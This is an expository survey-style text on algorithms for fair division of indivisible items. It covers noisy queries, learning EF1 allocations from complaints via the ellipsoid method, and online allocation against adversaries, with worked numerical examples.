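People make mistakes, especially when they have to judge large bundles. Li, Manurangsi and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity of Round-Robin Allocation with Potentially Noisy Queries*, restrict the questions to one or two items at a time, which they consider more realistic, and ask how many it takes to reproduce the outcome of round robin exactly. In their model, each answer to a comparison is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. Each answer to a value query is wrong with the same probability, and the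 wrong number can be anything. Errors are independent, even when the allocator repeats a question. If δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a different allocation, the number of questions is, up to constant factors:

| | Enough in every case | Sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, always correct | nm log(m/n) | nm + m log m |
| Values, always correct | nm | nm |
| Comparisons or values, sometimes wrong | nm log(m/δ) | nm log(1/δ) + m log(m/δ) |

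For a fixed number of agents and a fixed δ, errors increase the number of comparisons needed only by a constant factor, because sorting m items takes on the order of m log m comparisons even without errors. Errors increase the number of value queries by a larger factor, because one question per agent and item is enough without errors, but with errors the allocator has to repeat each question and take the most common answer.

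Suppose Ana and Ben each give values for eight items, and each answer is wrong 10% of the time. If the allocator asks each question once, there is only a 19% chance that all 16 numbers are correct. Asking each question five times raises this to at least 87%, and asking nine times, which takes 144 questions, raises it to over 98%.

Repeating a question doesn't help if the person gives the same wrong answer each time. Li and colleagues point out that a single persistent error can change the outcome, such as when the first person to pick confuses their two favourite items and somebody else also wants their true favourite. But the new outcome may still be EF1. Suppose Ana, choosing first among the laptop, bicycle, lamp and chair, mistakenly takes the bicycle. Ben takes the laptop, and Ana then gets the lamp and Ben the chair. Ana values her bundle at 35 and Ben's at 65, but without the laptop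 his is worth only 5 to her. The bounds in the table therefore overstate what an allocator needs if EF1 is the only goal.

If a company estimates a machine's value to each team from random simulations, more simulations improve the estimate but never make it exact. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for two agents with additive valuations, values between 0 and 1, and normally distributed errors. The goal is full envy-freeness, which is impossible for some sets of items, so the paper assumes a gap Δ, meaning that in some allocation each agent values their own bundle at least Δ more than the other's. Without a gap, a tiny error could decide whether an allocation is envy-free. The laptop example has no gap because it has no envy-free allocation.

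They found that the number of questions required is about

$$\frac{m^{2.5}}{\Delta^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, as long as Δ is well above $m^{1/4}$. For 10,000 items and a gap of 2,000, this comes to 2,500 questions, so the allocator doesn't even need to ask about every item. With a gap of 1,000, it comes to 10,000.

Under their allocation rule, the allocator averages the answers and gives an item to agent a if c times a's estimated value exceeds b's, and to b otherwise. The number c keeps the two sides balanced, because with c = 1 an agent who gave high values to everything would get everything. If there are too few questions to cover all the items, the allocator asks about a random sample and tosses a coin for each of the others. The coin tosses favour one agent or the other by an amount of order $\sqrt{m}$, and the allocation of the sampled items has to make up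 for it. Extending this to more agents, or to EF1, remains open.

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but may be unrealistic, since a person who has just valued a lamp at 10 will probably say 10 if asked again. The researchers acknowledge this, and their method never asks about the same item twice when there are too few questions to cover every item.

All these methods require an allocator who can question people before handing anything out and choose whom to ask about which items. In the eight-item example, Ana had to compare six items with two, a division nobody would seriously propose. Liu and colleagues describe research groups that share a laboratory. Each group's preferences over combinations of time slots depend on its members' schedules, and there are too many combinations to list in advance. The allocator can draw up a complete timetable for the coming week and hear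 who thinks it unfair, but cannot ask one group to choose between two sets of slots.

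## Learning from complaints about past allocations

A laboratory needs a new timetable every week, so an allocator who gets one wrong can try again. Liu and colleagues turned this into a model in which the same items come up for allocation in every round, and the allocator starts without knowing anyone's values. Each round has two steps:

1. The allocator proposes an allocation of all the items.
2. If it is EF1, the allocator learns this and can keep it. If not, the allocator hears one complaint, which is a pair (i, j) such that i would still envy j after the removal of any single item.

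When several pairs violate EF1, the allocator hears about only one of them, and the analysis assumes an adversary chooses the least helpful pair. This model is adapted from one Dana Angluin published in 1988, in which a learner proposes a rule for sorting examples into two classes and hears about one example the rule gets wrong.

### Giving the complainer an item

An obvious response to a complaint is to take an item from j and give it to i. If everyone has the same additive valuation v, this eventually works. Moving an item worth x from j to i changes the sum of the squared bundle values by

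$$-2x\,\bigl(v(A_j) - v(A_i) - x\bigr).$$

The bracket is positive because i envies j even without that item, so the sum never rises. Liu and colleagues use this to show that no allocation comes up twice, so the process ends. Their only bound on its length is the number of possible allocations, which is over a million for two people and 20 items.

When tastes differ, the process may never end. Suppose Ana and Ben run research groups that share a microscope, with three slots a week. The values come from an example by Liu and colleagues:

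| | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Ana starts with Monday and Friday, and Ben with Wednesday. Ben values his slot at 1 and Ana's two slots at 7, or at 2 with Monday removed, so he complains. The allocator moves Friday to him. Ana now has only Monday, which she values at 1, and she values Ben's two slots at 7, or at 2 with Wednesday removed. She complains, the allocator moves Friday back, and Ben complains again. Moving Monday to Ben in the first week would have solved the problem, but the allocator can't know that.

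Another rule that would help Ana and Ben is to swap the two people's entire bundles whenever an old allocation comes up again. But Liu and colleagues found a case with six agents and 12 items in which even this rule keeps cycling through the same allocations.

### Keeping a set of possible values

Each complaint says something about the complainer's values, and the rule above forgets it as soon as the item has moved. For goods with additive values, Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps track of it:

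1. For each agent, keep the set of valuations that are consistent with the agent's complaints so far. At the start, this set contains every way of giving each item a value between 0 and 1.
2. For each agent, guess the valuation at the centre of the set.
3. Compute an allocation that would be EF1 if all the guesses were right, for example by round robin, and propose it.
4. If the complaint (i, j) comes back, write down what it implies about i's true values, which is that $v_i(A_i) < v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\})$ for every item g in $A_j$.
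5. Remove from i's set every valuation that breaks one of these inequalities, leave the other agents' sets alone, and return to step 2.

Limiting values to the range from 0 to 1 loses nothing, because rescaling an agent's values doesn't affect envy.

Every complaint rules out the current guess. Let $\hat v_i$ be the guess for agent i. The proposed allocation is EF1 under the guesses, so some item g in $A_j$ satisfies

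$$\hat v_i(A_i) \ge \hat v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}).$$

The complaint implies that i's true values satisfy the opposite inequality for every item in $A_j$, including this one. The guess therefore violates at least one inequality from step 4, while the true valuation satisfies them all and stays in the set.

The algorithm guesses the centre so that each complaint rules out many valuations, not only the guess. Similarly, to find an unknown number between 0 and 1, we would guess ½, learn whether it is too high or too low, and discard half the range. With m items, a valuation is a point with m coordinates. Each inequality in step 4 describes a flat boundary (a plane if there are three items), with the true valuation on one side and the guess on the boundary or on the other side. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that a flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the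 volume, or about 37%, on each side. If the guess is the centre of gravity, each complaint therefore discards at least 37% of the complainer's set.

Finding the centre of gravity is very hard in general, as *Convex Optimization* (2014) explains. The ellipsoid method encloses the set in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball whose centre is easy to calculate, and uses that centre as the guess. After a complaint, it cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre, keeps the half that contains the true valuation, and finds the smallest ellipsoid that covers that half. If the old ellipsoid was a ball of radius R, the new centre lies R/(m + 1) away from the old one, in the kept half. The new ellipsoid is narrower in the direction of that shift and slightly wider in the directions perpendicular to it.

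The new ellipsoid includes some valuations that the complaint had ruled out, but its volume is at most $e^{-1/(2m)}$ times the old volume. With three items, it has 84% of the old volume, and with 20 items it has 97.5%. If the new centre violates an inequality that the allocator already knows, the allocator can cut again without proposing another allocation.

### One round by hand

Dividing by 5 puts the microscope values between 0 and 1, so Ana's are 0.2, 1 and 0.4, and Ben's are 1, 0.2 and 0.4. The allocator doesn't know these values and guesses ½ for every slot and both people. Ana picks first in round robin, and ties go to the earlier day, so she gets Monday and Friday and Ben gets Wednesday. If the guesses were right, Ben would have ½ and would value Ana's slots at 1, or ½ with either one removed, so the allocation would be EF1. In fact he complains, as before.

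Let a, b and c be Ben's values for Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Removing Monday from Ana's bundle gives b < c, and removing Friday gives b < a. The allocator learns that Wednesday is Ben's least favourite day, which contradicts the guess that he values all three equally. Each slot is the least valuable in a third of the valuations in Ben's original set, so one third of them satisfy both inequalities.

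The ellipsoid method starts with the smallest ball that contains the whole set, which has centre (½, ½, ½) and radius about 0.87. Cutting along b = c moves the centre by a quarter of the radius, about 0.22, to roughly (0.50, 0.35, 0.65). The new centre also satisfies b < a, so no second cut is needed.

In the second week, Ana picks Monday again, because the guess for her hasn't changed. Ben gets Friday, his guessed favourite among the remaining slots, and Ana gets Wednesday. In the original units, Ana values her own slots at 6 and Ben's at 2. Ben values his own slot at 2 and Ana's slots at 6, or 1 without Monday, so the allocation is EF1 after a single complaint.

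The guesses are still poor. The allocator thinks that Ana likes all three days equally and that Friday is Ben's favourite. But there are no more complaints, so the allocator learns nothing else, and Ana and Ben keep their timetable even though exchanging Monday for Friday would raise Ana's value from 6 to 7 and Ben's from 2 to 5.

### How many complaints this can take

Liu and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is polynomial in the numbers of agents, items and digits in the values. They do so by showing that each ellipsoid is smaller than the last but must always contain a small region around the true valuation.

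Suppose four groups share 20 slots and value each slot at a whole number from 0 to 100. After division by 100, every violation is by at least 0.01, so shifting each of the 20 values by up to 0.0005 can't contradict any complaint. The set of consistent valuations therefore always contains a box with sides of at least 0.0005. The ellipsoid loses only 2.5% of its volume with each complaint, so one group can make at most about 6,600 complaints before the ellipsoid is too small to contain the box. The limit for all four groups is about 26,000 complaints, or 500 years of weekly timetables. Guessing the centre of gravity of the set of consistent valuations instead reduces the limit to 331 complaints per group, or about 25 years for all four.

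These are worst cases, with an adversary choosing the complaints. The typical number may be much smaller, as it was for Ana and Ben, but the paper has no experiments testing this. *Convex Optimization* reports that almost nobody uses the ellipsoid method in practice, because the ellipsoid shrinks almost as slowly on easy problems as on hard ones. An allocator could instead use a method that Vaidya published in 1989, which needs far fewer cuts and also avoids calculating a centre of gravity.

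The same approach works for other kinds of complaint. When some items are chores, values range from −1 to 1, and each complaint also implies inequalities about removing a chore from the complainer's own bundle. For PROP1, the complaint only has to name the person whose share is too small. For EF1, naming that person isn't enough, because "I envy somebody" means only that at least one of n − 1 groups of inequalities holds. The valuations consistent with that may form separate regions, with no single boundary that rules out the guess.

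### When values don't add up

Microscope slots often interact, since an experiment may need two in a row. For general monotone valuations, the allocator would have to track a value for every bundle, and 20 slots form more than a million bundles. Liu and colleagues instead have the allocator put the items in a fixed order and give each agent a block of consecutive items. With 20 slots, there are only 210 such blocks. Ayumi Igarashi proved in 2023 that an EF1 allocation of this kind always exists for monotone valuations, whatever the order. Liu and colleagues independently proved a slightly weaker result, in which each agent may get one extra item besides their block.

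Suppose agent i has block I, agent j has block J, and i complains about j. The allocator can then rule out every allocation that gives I to i and J to anyone else. Each complaint rules out a new combination of one agent and two blocks, and no complaint can rule out an EF1 allocation. There are therefore at most as many complaints as combinations, which number on the order of $nm^4$. For ten groups and 20 slots, this is fewer than 150,000, although there are about 36 trillion ways to cut the slots into ten blocks and assign them.

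Working out what to propose next is difficult. Deciding whether any block allocation avoids a given list of forbidden combinations is NP-complete. The allocator can instead guess a value for every block and look for a block allocation that is EF1 under the guesses. Such an allocation always exists, but the proof relies on Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result that guarantees a solution without giving a fast way to find it. Liu and colleagues suspected that the search was PPAD-complete, which would make it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

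Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (October 2026) proved this for blocks without extra items in *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations*, even when every good is worth 1 to one person and 0 to everybody else. They start with a cake that must be divided into connected pieces. For each person, they place goods along the cake at equal steps of that person's value, so that the number of these goods in a piece roughly measures what the piece is worth to them. An EF1 allocation of the goods in blocks then gives an almost envy-free division of the cake. They show that finding such a division is hard by encoding a game in the positions of the cuts, so that any solution would give an approximate equilibrium of the game. An initial version of the encoding came from ChatGPT.

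Without the blocks, these hard cases would be trivial, because the allocator could give each good to the one agent who wants it. Blocks are useful only because they limit the number of complaints. Whether another restriction would allow both few complaints and fast computation is an open question. The hardness also depends on having many agents. With four groups and 20 slots, there are only 42,504 ways to cut and assign the blocks, and a computer can check them all.

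### Hearing less, or hearing everything

Suppose the allocator learns only whether an allocation is EF1, and not who is unhappy. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of proposals can then grow exponentially with the number of agents, even if all agents have the same values and every item is worth either 0 or 1.

Their proof uses the fact that every failed proposal gets the same answer. An allocator who follows a fixed procedure is therefore working through a fixed list of allocations until one succeeds. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each item is worth 1 or 0. An allocation is EF1 only if, for some number k, every bundle contains k or k + 1 valuable items. For a bundle of two or more items, the probability of this is at most ¾ for any given k. With at least two items per agent, spread as evenly as possible, the probability that all n bundles satisfy it is at most $(3/4)^n$. Less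 even allocations do no better. Adding up the possible values of k shows that a list must contain at least

$$\frac{(4/3)^{n}}{\lfloor m/n \rfloor + 1}$$

allocations to be sure of success, and choosing the proposals at random doesn't help. For ten agents and 20 items, this is only six proposals, but for 100 agents and 200 items it is about a trillion. For a fixed number of agents, trying every block allocation takes a number of proposals that is polynomial in m, so the four groups would need at most 42,504.

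If the allocator instead hears about every pair that violates EF1, it can imitate envy-cycle elimination, which hands out items one at a time and trades bundles around cycles of envy. That procedure works with incomplete allocations, but the allocator must hand out every item in every round. It therefore gives all the leftover items to one agent and ignores any complaint by or about that agent. It then repeats the round twice, giving the leftovers to a second agent and then a third. Every pair leaves out at least one of these three agents, so every pair is checked in at least one round.

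Envy-cycle elimination also needs to know who envies whom, but the allocator hears only about envy that remains whichever single item is removed. It therefore tries giving the next item to each agent in turn. If nobody complains, that agent keeps it. If p complains about i's bundle with the new item, p must have envied i already, because otherwise removing that item would end the envy. If someone complains wherever the item goes, everyone is envied by someone, so there is a circle of envy and the agents in it can trade bundles. The whole process takes on the order of $mn^3$ proposals and needs at least three agents. For two agents, a simpler search takes on the order of log m proposals.

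| What the allocator hears | Additive values | Monotone values, goods only |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the allocation is EF1 | Rounds can grow exponentially with n | The same, but polynomial in m for fixed n |
| One violating pair | Polynomial rounds and fast computation | Of the order of $nm^4$ rounds, with no known fast computation |
| Every violating pair | Of the order of $mn^3$ rounds and fast computation | The same |

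The bottom row assumes goods and at least three agents. Its method is fast in theory but would be unpleasant in practice, because while the allocator is placing the first of 20 slots, one group gets at least 19 of them for the week. Liu and colleagues also consider it risky to rely on everyone reporting all their envy, but note that if the allocator hears only one complaint, chosen at random from all the violations, repeating the same allocation will eventually reveal the rest.

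### Whether complaints match EF1

All these results assume that the complaints are true. The adversary can choose which violation to report but can't invent one. But people may well complain about EF1 allocations. In the pirate experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, participants with EF1 allocations often swapped their bundles for better ones.

Suppose Ben complains about the second timetable, in which he has Friday and Ana has the other two days. He envies her because he values his slot at 2 and hers at 6 in total. But the allocator treats the complaint as an EF1 violation and concludes that he values Friday less than Monday and less than Wednesday. His first complaint implied that he values Wednesday less than Friday. No valuation satisfies both, so Ben's set is empty and the algorithm can't continue.

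If the allocator cautiously took each complaint to mean only that Ben prefers Ana's bundle to his own, it would propose the same timetable again here. The complaint would give the true inequality c < a + b, which the current guess already satisfies, with Friday at 0.65 and the other two days at 0.85 together.

People may also complain about the size of their own share rather than about what someone else has. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* found that participants were more likely to consider their bundles acceptable when they received a larger share of the total value. The PROP1 version of the algorithm may suit such complaints better, because it doesn't require knowing whom the complainer envies.

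An allocation can also violate EF1 without anyone noticing or complaining. Usually, an allocation is considered acceptable if it gives nobody a reason to be too dissatisfied, but Liu and colleagues also describe a more practical reading, on which it is acceptable if nobody actually is too dissatisfied. They think it is justified to keep using such an allocation until somebody complains. This fits their guarantees, which limit the number of complaints, not the number of weeks.

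Relying on complaints is reasonable if complaining is easy and everyone can see the whole timetable. But a new group may keep quiet to avoid annoying its colleagues, or may not know what the others have. The algorithm never changes its guess for a group that never complains, so it would keep assuming that the group likes all the slots equally, while the groups that complain would get timetables that take their preferences into account.

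### Fair every week, unfair over a month

The algorithm also evaluates each week separately. *Repeatedly Matching Items to Agents Fairly and Efficiently* (2022) points out that an allocation that is fair once may not be fair when repeated. After four weeks of the timetable that the algorithm settled on, Ben has had slots worth 8 to him, and he values Ana's at 24. Removing one of Ana's Mondays still leaves 19, so the month's allocation is not EF1 even though each week's is.

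Exchanging Ana's and Ben's bundles every other week would solve this. In the exchanged weeks, Ana would have only Friday, which she values at 2. She would value Ben's slots at 6, but at only 1 without Wednesday, so the exchanged timetable is also EF1. After two weeks, each of them has had every slot once, so neither envies the other. With other values, the exchanged timetable might fail EF1, and the allocator would only find out by trying it.

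Fairness over time doesn't require fairness in every round. In an example from *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023), one agent values two items at 4 and 5, and the other values them at 3 and 9. The first agent gets both items for two rounds, and then the second agent gets both for two rounds. After four rounds they have received the same things, so neither envies the other, but each round violates EF1. An allocator who went by the complaints after each round would hear one every time and would abandon a schedule that was going to even out.

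Another difficulty with repeating the allocation over many months is that what laboratories want from shared facilities usually changes. Once Ben's group finishes the project that made Monday so valuable, his old complaints no longer describe his values, and the allocator has to know when to discard them.

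## Allocating items one at a time when values are shown on arrival

In the online model, items arrive one at a time. When an item arrives, the allocator learns its value to each agent and must immediately and permanently give it to one of them. A food bank, for example, can't take back a crate of fruit once a pantry has handed it out. The allocator doesn't know which items will come next or when they will stop coming.

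Envy-cycle elimination keeps the allocation EF1 after every item, but it relies on trades, which are impossible once agents have received their items. Without those trades, three items are enough to break EF1.

### Three items that defeat every rule

Suppose there are two agents with additive valuations, and item 1 is worth 1 to both. Call the agent who gets it A and the other one B. The next two items then have these values:

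| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

If A also gets item 2, B has nothing. Removing item 1 from A's bundle leaves item 2, which B values at 0.1, so the allocation isn't EF1.

If B gets item 2, each agent has one item and the allocation is EF1 for now. But item 3 then has nowhere to go:

- If A gets it, B values their own bundle at 0.1 and A's at 2, or at 1 with either item removed.
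- If B gets it, A values their own bundle at 1 and B's at 12, or at 2 without item 2.

So the allocator can't keep the allocation EF1 after every item. Aiming for EF1 only at the end doesn't help. Giving item 2 to A and then item 3 to B would make the allocation EF1, but the sequence might stop after item 2.

Settling for a fraction of EF1 doesn't help either. If A's values for items 2 and 3 are 1,000,000 and 10,000 instead of 10 and 2, and B values item 2 at 0.0001, every choice leaves someone with at most a ten-thousandth of what EF1 requires. Neoh and Teh (2026) proved in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* that no online rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of even PROP1, which is weaker than EF1, even if the allocator knows the number of items in advance. Their proof uses each agent's slack, the amount by which they pass the PROP1 test, measured against the best item they don't have.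 A hostile sequence of items can keep lowering one agent's slack while holding the other's in a fixed range. Once both are low enough, a last item that both agents want leaves whoever doesn't get it below the required fraction.

According to Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, an allocator who knows the whole sequence in advance can always keep the allocation EF1 after every item with two agents, but not always with three or more.

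### When everyone agrees on the values

The counterexample works only if the agents value item 2 differently. If all agents have the same valuation v, giving each new item to an agent whose bundle is worth the least keeps the allocation EF1 after every item.

When all agents have identical values, nobody envies the agent whose bundle is worth the least, so giving each arriving item to that agent is envy-cycle elimination without any trades. The same proof shows that the allocation is envy-free up to one item. Nobody envied agent j just before j received their last item, and bundles only grow, so removing that item ends everyone's envy of j.

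Suppose Ana and Ben agree that five arriving items are worth 8, 5, 6, 3 and 9. Ana gets the 8, and Ben gets the 5 and then the 6, which takes him to 11. Ana gets the 3, which brings her to 11 as well. If the tie goes to Ana, she also gets the 9 and ends with 20, while Ben has 11. Without the 9 she would have 11, the same as Ben, so the allocation is EF1.

*EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the result for additive valuations, but the proof doesn't use additivity. The proof also works if the agents' valuations are multiples of one another, since rescaling doesn't change who envies whom. A food bank whose pantries all judge a delivery by its weight could use this rule for years without any pantry ever falling behind another by more than one delivery.

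A similar rule keeps the allocation envy-free up to one item when agents have different tastes but either like an item (value 1) or don't (value 0). Each item goes to whichever of the agents who like it has the fewest liked items so far. Suppose agent i likes some of agent j's items. When j received the last of these, i was also eligible for it, so i already had at least as many liked items as j. Agent j's bundle is therefore worth at most one more to i than i's own. This rule, called Balanced Like, comes from a 2015 paper by Martin Aleksandrov and colleagues about a food bank.

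### Three views of the future

For general additive values, researchers have mostly stopped asking for EF1 and instead limit the size of the envy. They scale the values so that no item is worth more than 1 to anyone, and measure the largest envy between any two agents after T items:

$$\text{Envy}_T = \max_{i,j}\,\bigl(v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)\bigr).$$

An EF1 allocation has envy of at most 1 on this scale, however many items there are. An online rule has vanishing envy if $\text{Envy}_T / T$ tends to zero, so total envy may grow, but more slowly than the number of items.

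How much envy a rule can rule out depends on what determines the values. Researchers describe the worst case as a game against an adversary, and there are three main versions:

- An adaptive adversary chooses each item's values after seeing who received all the earlier ones.
- An oblivious adversary knows the allocator's rule but must fix the whole sequence before the allocator tosses any coins.
- With random draws, each item's values come from a fixed probability distribution, independently of the other items.

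Donors rarely decide what to give a food bank based on who received earlier donations, so the adaptive model is usually too pessimistic for food banks. It fits better when earlier decisions affect later arrivals. *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge, 2026) gives the example of feedback loops in recommender systems.

An oblivious adversary is weaker than an adaptive one only if the allocator uses randomness. Against a deterministic rule, it can work out every decision in advance and write down the same sequence that an adaptive adversary would have produced.

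### Adaptive adversaries and the square root of T

Some natural rules do very badly, such as giving each item to the agent who values it most. If every item is worth 1 to Ana and ½ to Ben, Ana gets everything, and after 10,000 items Ben's envy is 5,000.

Giving each item to the most envious agent does no better. Suppose Ana is the most envious, and the next item is worth almost nothing to her and 1 to Ben. She gets it, her envy barely changes, and Ben's rises by 1. Ben soon becomes the most envious, and the next item is worth almost nothing to him and 1 to Ana. If items keep arriving this way, after 10,000 of them each agent envies the other by about 5,000, and both would gain from swapping bundles.

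Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time*, showed that ignoring the values altogether works much better. If the allocator gives each item to an agent chosen uniformly at random, the expected envy is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \log T}{n}}.$$

The proof begins by finding the adversary's best reply to random assignment. With the other values held fixed, the expected maximum envy is a convex function of any one value, because it is an average of maxima of linear functions. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an end of the interval, so the adversary can maximize the expected maximum envy using only the values 0 and 1.

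Changing a 0 to a 1 never hurts the adversary either. If agent i values an item at 1 instead of 0, i's envy falls when i gets the item and rises when someone else does. For every outcome in which the fall matters, there is an equally likely one in which the item goes to the person i envies most and i's envy rises by the same amount. The adversary can therefore make every item worth 1 to everyone, whatever has happened before.

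What remains is a random walk. Each item raises i's envy of j by 1 with probability 1/n, when j gets it, and lowers it by 1 with probability 1/n, when i gets it. These steps are independent and average zero, and each has variance 2/n, so the envy after T items has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2T/n}$. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random steps, gives

$$\Pr\bigl[v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i) \ge \lambda\bigr] \;\le\; \exp\left(-\frac{3n\lambda^2}{12T + 2n\lambda}\right).$$

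The probability falls so fast as λ grows that summing it over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs increases the bound on the envy by only a logarithmic factor.

With two agents and T = 10,000, the standard deviation is 100. One agent will usually be ahead, and the other's envy averages about 80, whereas EF1 allows at most 1. By the bound, the chance that envy reaches 400 is below 0.1%. With ten agents, the standard deviation for each pair falls to about 45, but the largest envy among the 90 ordered pairs still averages about 97.

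An envy of 80 is much more than one item's worth but a small share of what each agent receives. When every item is worth 1, each of the two agents gets about 5,000 items, so the envy is less than 2% of a bundle's value. After a million items, the average envy would be about 800, or less than 0.2% of a bundle's value.

Benadè and colleagues give a deterministic rule with a similar guarantee. It assigns each ordered pair of agents a penalty that grows exponentially with the first agent's envy of the second, and gives each item to the agent that minimizes the total penalty. Suppose the penalty is $e^{\text{envy}/2}$, Ana's envy is 3 and Ben's is 1, and the next item is worth 0.2 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Giving it to Ana changes the envies to 2.8 and 2, for a total penalty of 6.8. Giving it to Ben changes them to 3.2 and 0, for a total of 6.0, so Ben gets the item although Ana is more envious.

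The actual penalties also shrink slightly over time, at a rate chosen so that giving the item to a random agent wouldn't increase the total on average. At least one choice of recipient therefore doesn't increase it. The total starts below 1, and a pair whose envy ended above $10\sqrt{T \log n / n}$ would contribute more than 1 by itself, so no pair's envy can end above that bound. For two agents and 10,000 items, this guarantees an envy of at most 589.

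No rule can guarantee envy much below the square root of T. In Benadè and colleagues' lower bound for two agents, L and R, the adversary sets each item's values based on how many more items one agent has than the other. When L is ahead by d items, the next item is worth 1 to L and $v_d$ to R, where $v_0 = 1$ and the later values fall in smaller and smaller steps. When R is ahead, the values are swapped.

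As L's lead over R grows to K items, R's envy rises to $v_0 + v_1 + \dots + v_{K-1}$. If the allocator then alternates between them, each item that goes to L is worth $v_{K-1}$ to R, and each item that goes to R is worth only $v_K$. R's envy therefore rises by $v_{K-1} - v_K$ with each pair of items. The allocator has to choose between a large lead, which creates a lot of envy immediately, and a small lead, where the differences are larger and add up over thousands of items.

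With the values $v_d = (d+1)^r - d^r$, both options lead to large envy. For r = 0.9, the first four values are 1, 0.87, 0.82 and 0.79. The allocator's best choice of K is on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, and the envy is then at least on the order of $T^{r/2}$, for any r below 1. With 10,000 items and r = 0.9, the envy reaches about 23 even if the allocator plays perfectly, which means keeping one agent 16 or 17 items ahead. The adversary can make all later items worthless, so the envy remains. The best possible guarantee for two agents and 10,000 items against an adaptive adversary is therefore between about 23 and 80.

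### Oblivious adversaries and discrepancy theory

An oblivious adversary can't choose values in response to earlier allocations, so envy can be kept far smaller than against an adversary that can. The proof comes from discrepancy theory, the study of how evenly a collection can be split by several measures at once. In a classic problem that Joel Spencer introduced in 1977, vectors (lists of numbers) arrive one at a time and must each go into one of two piles. The goal is to keep the piles' sums close in every coordinate.

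An item is such a vector, with one coordinate for each agent's value. If the sums of two bundles are close in every coordinate, no agent values one bundle much more than the other, so nobody has much envy. The balancing problem is stricter than low envy requires, because it also rules out Ana valuing her own bundle much more than Ben's, which would do no harm.

In 2021, Ryan Alweiss and colleagues found a simple rule for the balancing problem, which places each vector by a coin toss slightly biased towards the pile where it would reduce the current imbalance. When the rule is used to divide items, envy stays on the order of log T. Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy*, improved this to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$ for any number of agents, building on a 2024 result for two piles. They also proved that no rule can do substantially better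 with high probability. For T = 10,000, $\sqrt{\log T}$ is about 3 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, though the bounds also contain constants. The proof considers a tree of all the sequences an adversary could send and shows that good choices exist throughout it. The tree is far too big for a computer, so the coin-tossing rule is more practical.

Envy this small does not mean that the allocation is close to EF1. If we divide the values in the three-item counterexample by 10, the largest becomes 1. If B gets item 2 and A gets the other two, B's envy is only 0.19, which is very small by the standard of this subsection. But B values each of A's items at 0.1 or less, so the allocation still isn't EF1. Additive bounds compare envy with the most valuable item that could arrive, while EF1 compares it with the items in the envied bundle.

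An oblivious adversary can use the counterexample too. It tosses one coin in advance to decide which agent will value item 2 at 10, and another to decide whether item 3 will arrive. Both agents value item 1 at 1, so the allocator can't tell them apart, and half the time it gives item 1 to the agent who will value item 2 at 10. In that case, giving item 2 to the same agent can lead to an EF1 allocation only if item 3 arrives, and giving it to the other agent can do so only if item 3 doesn't arrive. The allocator guesses correctly at most half the time, so its chance of ending with an EF1 allocation is at most ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%. This is an average over four possible sequences, so for at least one of them the chance is at most 75%.

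Chen and Long (2026), in *Randomized Online Fair Division*, proved a general version of this. With n agents, no rule can guarantee even a small positive fraction of EF1 with probability above (n + 1)/(2n), which is 75% for two agents and 55% for ten. Cohen and colleagues, whose paper came out the same month (September 2026), found that the probability can be exponentially small in the number of agents.

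The hard sequences in that proof begin with about one item per agent, most of them worth the same to everyone. A few late items follow, and the adversary's hidden coin tosses decide which are valuable and to which group of agents. If the allocator leaves many agents without an early item, most of them depend on a valuable late item for their group. If almost everyone outside a small set of agents has an early item, few agents can take a valuable late item without causing envy that removing one item would not eliminate. Either way, the allocator needs many hidden coin tosses to be favorable.

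The theorem matters mainly for very large groups. The bound in the proof is $4e^{-q/128}$, where q is a multiple of 16 and there are at least 1,024q agents, so it falls below 100% only with at least 196,608 agents. Chen and Long's bound is informative for smaller groups, such as a family or a city's food pantries.

Weaker standards can still be met. Cohen and colleagues studied the rule that gives each item to a random agent among those who value it at all, and asked how many items must be removed from a bundle to end most of the envy. For two agents, there is a 99.9% chance that each values their own bundle at least 90% as much as the other's after its 150 best items are removed. This holds whether there are a thousand items or a million. Chen and Long found a rule that, for large numbers of agents, almost certainly gives everyone about 38% of what PROP1 requires. The rule offers each item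 to the agents in a fixed order, and each agent accepts exactly one in every k items of similar value that they are offered, which prevents long runs of bad luck.

### Giving up efficiency

Random assignment wastes much of the items' value because it gives people things that others want more. An allocation is α-Pareto efficient if no other allocation gives every agent more than 1/α times as much value as it does. With n agents, random assignment gives each agent 1/n of their total value on average, so it is 1/n-Pareto efficient in expectation, or 1/2 for two agents.

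Zeng and Psomas (2019), in *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division*, proved that no rule with vanishing envy can guarantee more efficiency than this, even against an oblivious adversary. Suppose that 5,000 items are worth 1 to Ana and 0.1 to Ben, and the next 5,000 are worth 0.1 to Ana and 1 to Ben. The efficient choice gives each of them the 5,000 items they value more. But halfway through, Ben would have nothing and would envy Ana by 500, and this envy would persist if the remaining items turned out to be worthless. In longer sequences like this, the envy would still be 5% of the total number of items, so it wouldn't vanish.

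A rule with vanishing envy must therefore split both the early and the later items almost equally when the sequence is long enough. Each agent then gets 55% of what the efficient allocation would give them, which is also the average under random assignment. The adversary can bring this share arbitrarily close to 50% by replacing 0.1 with a smaller number.

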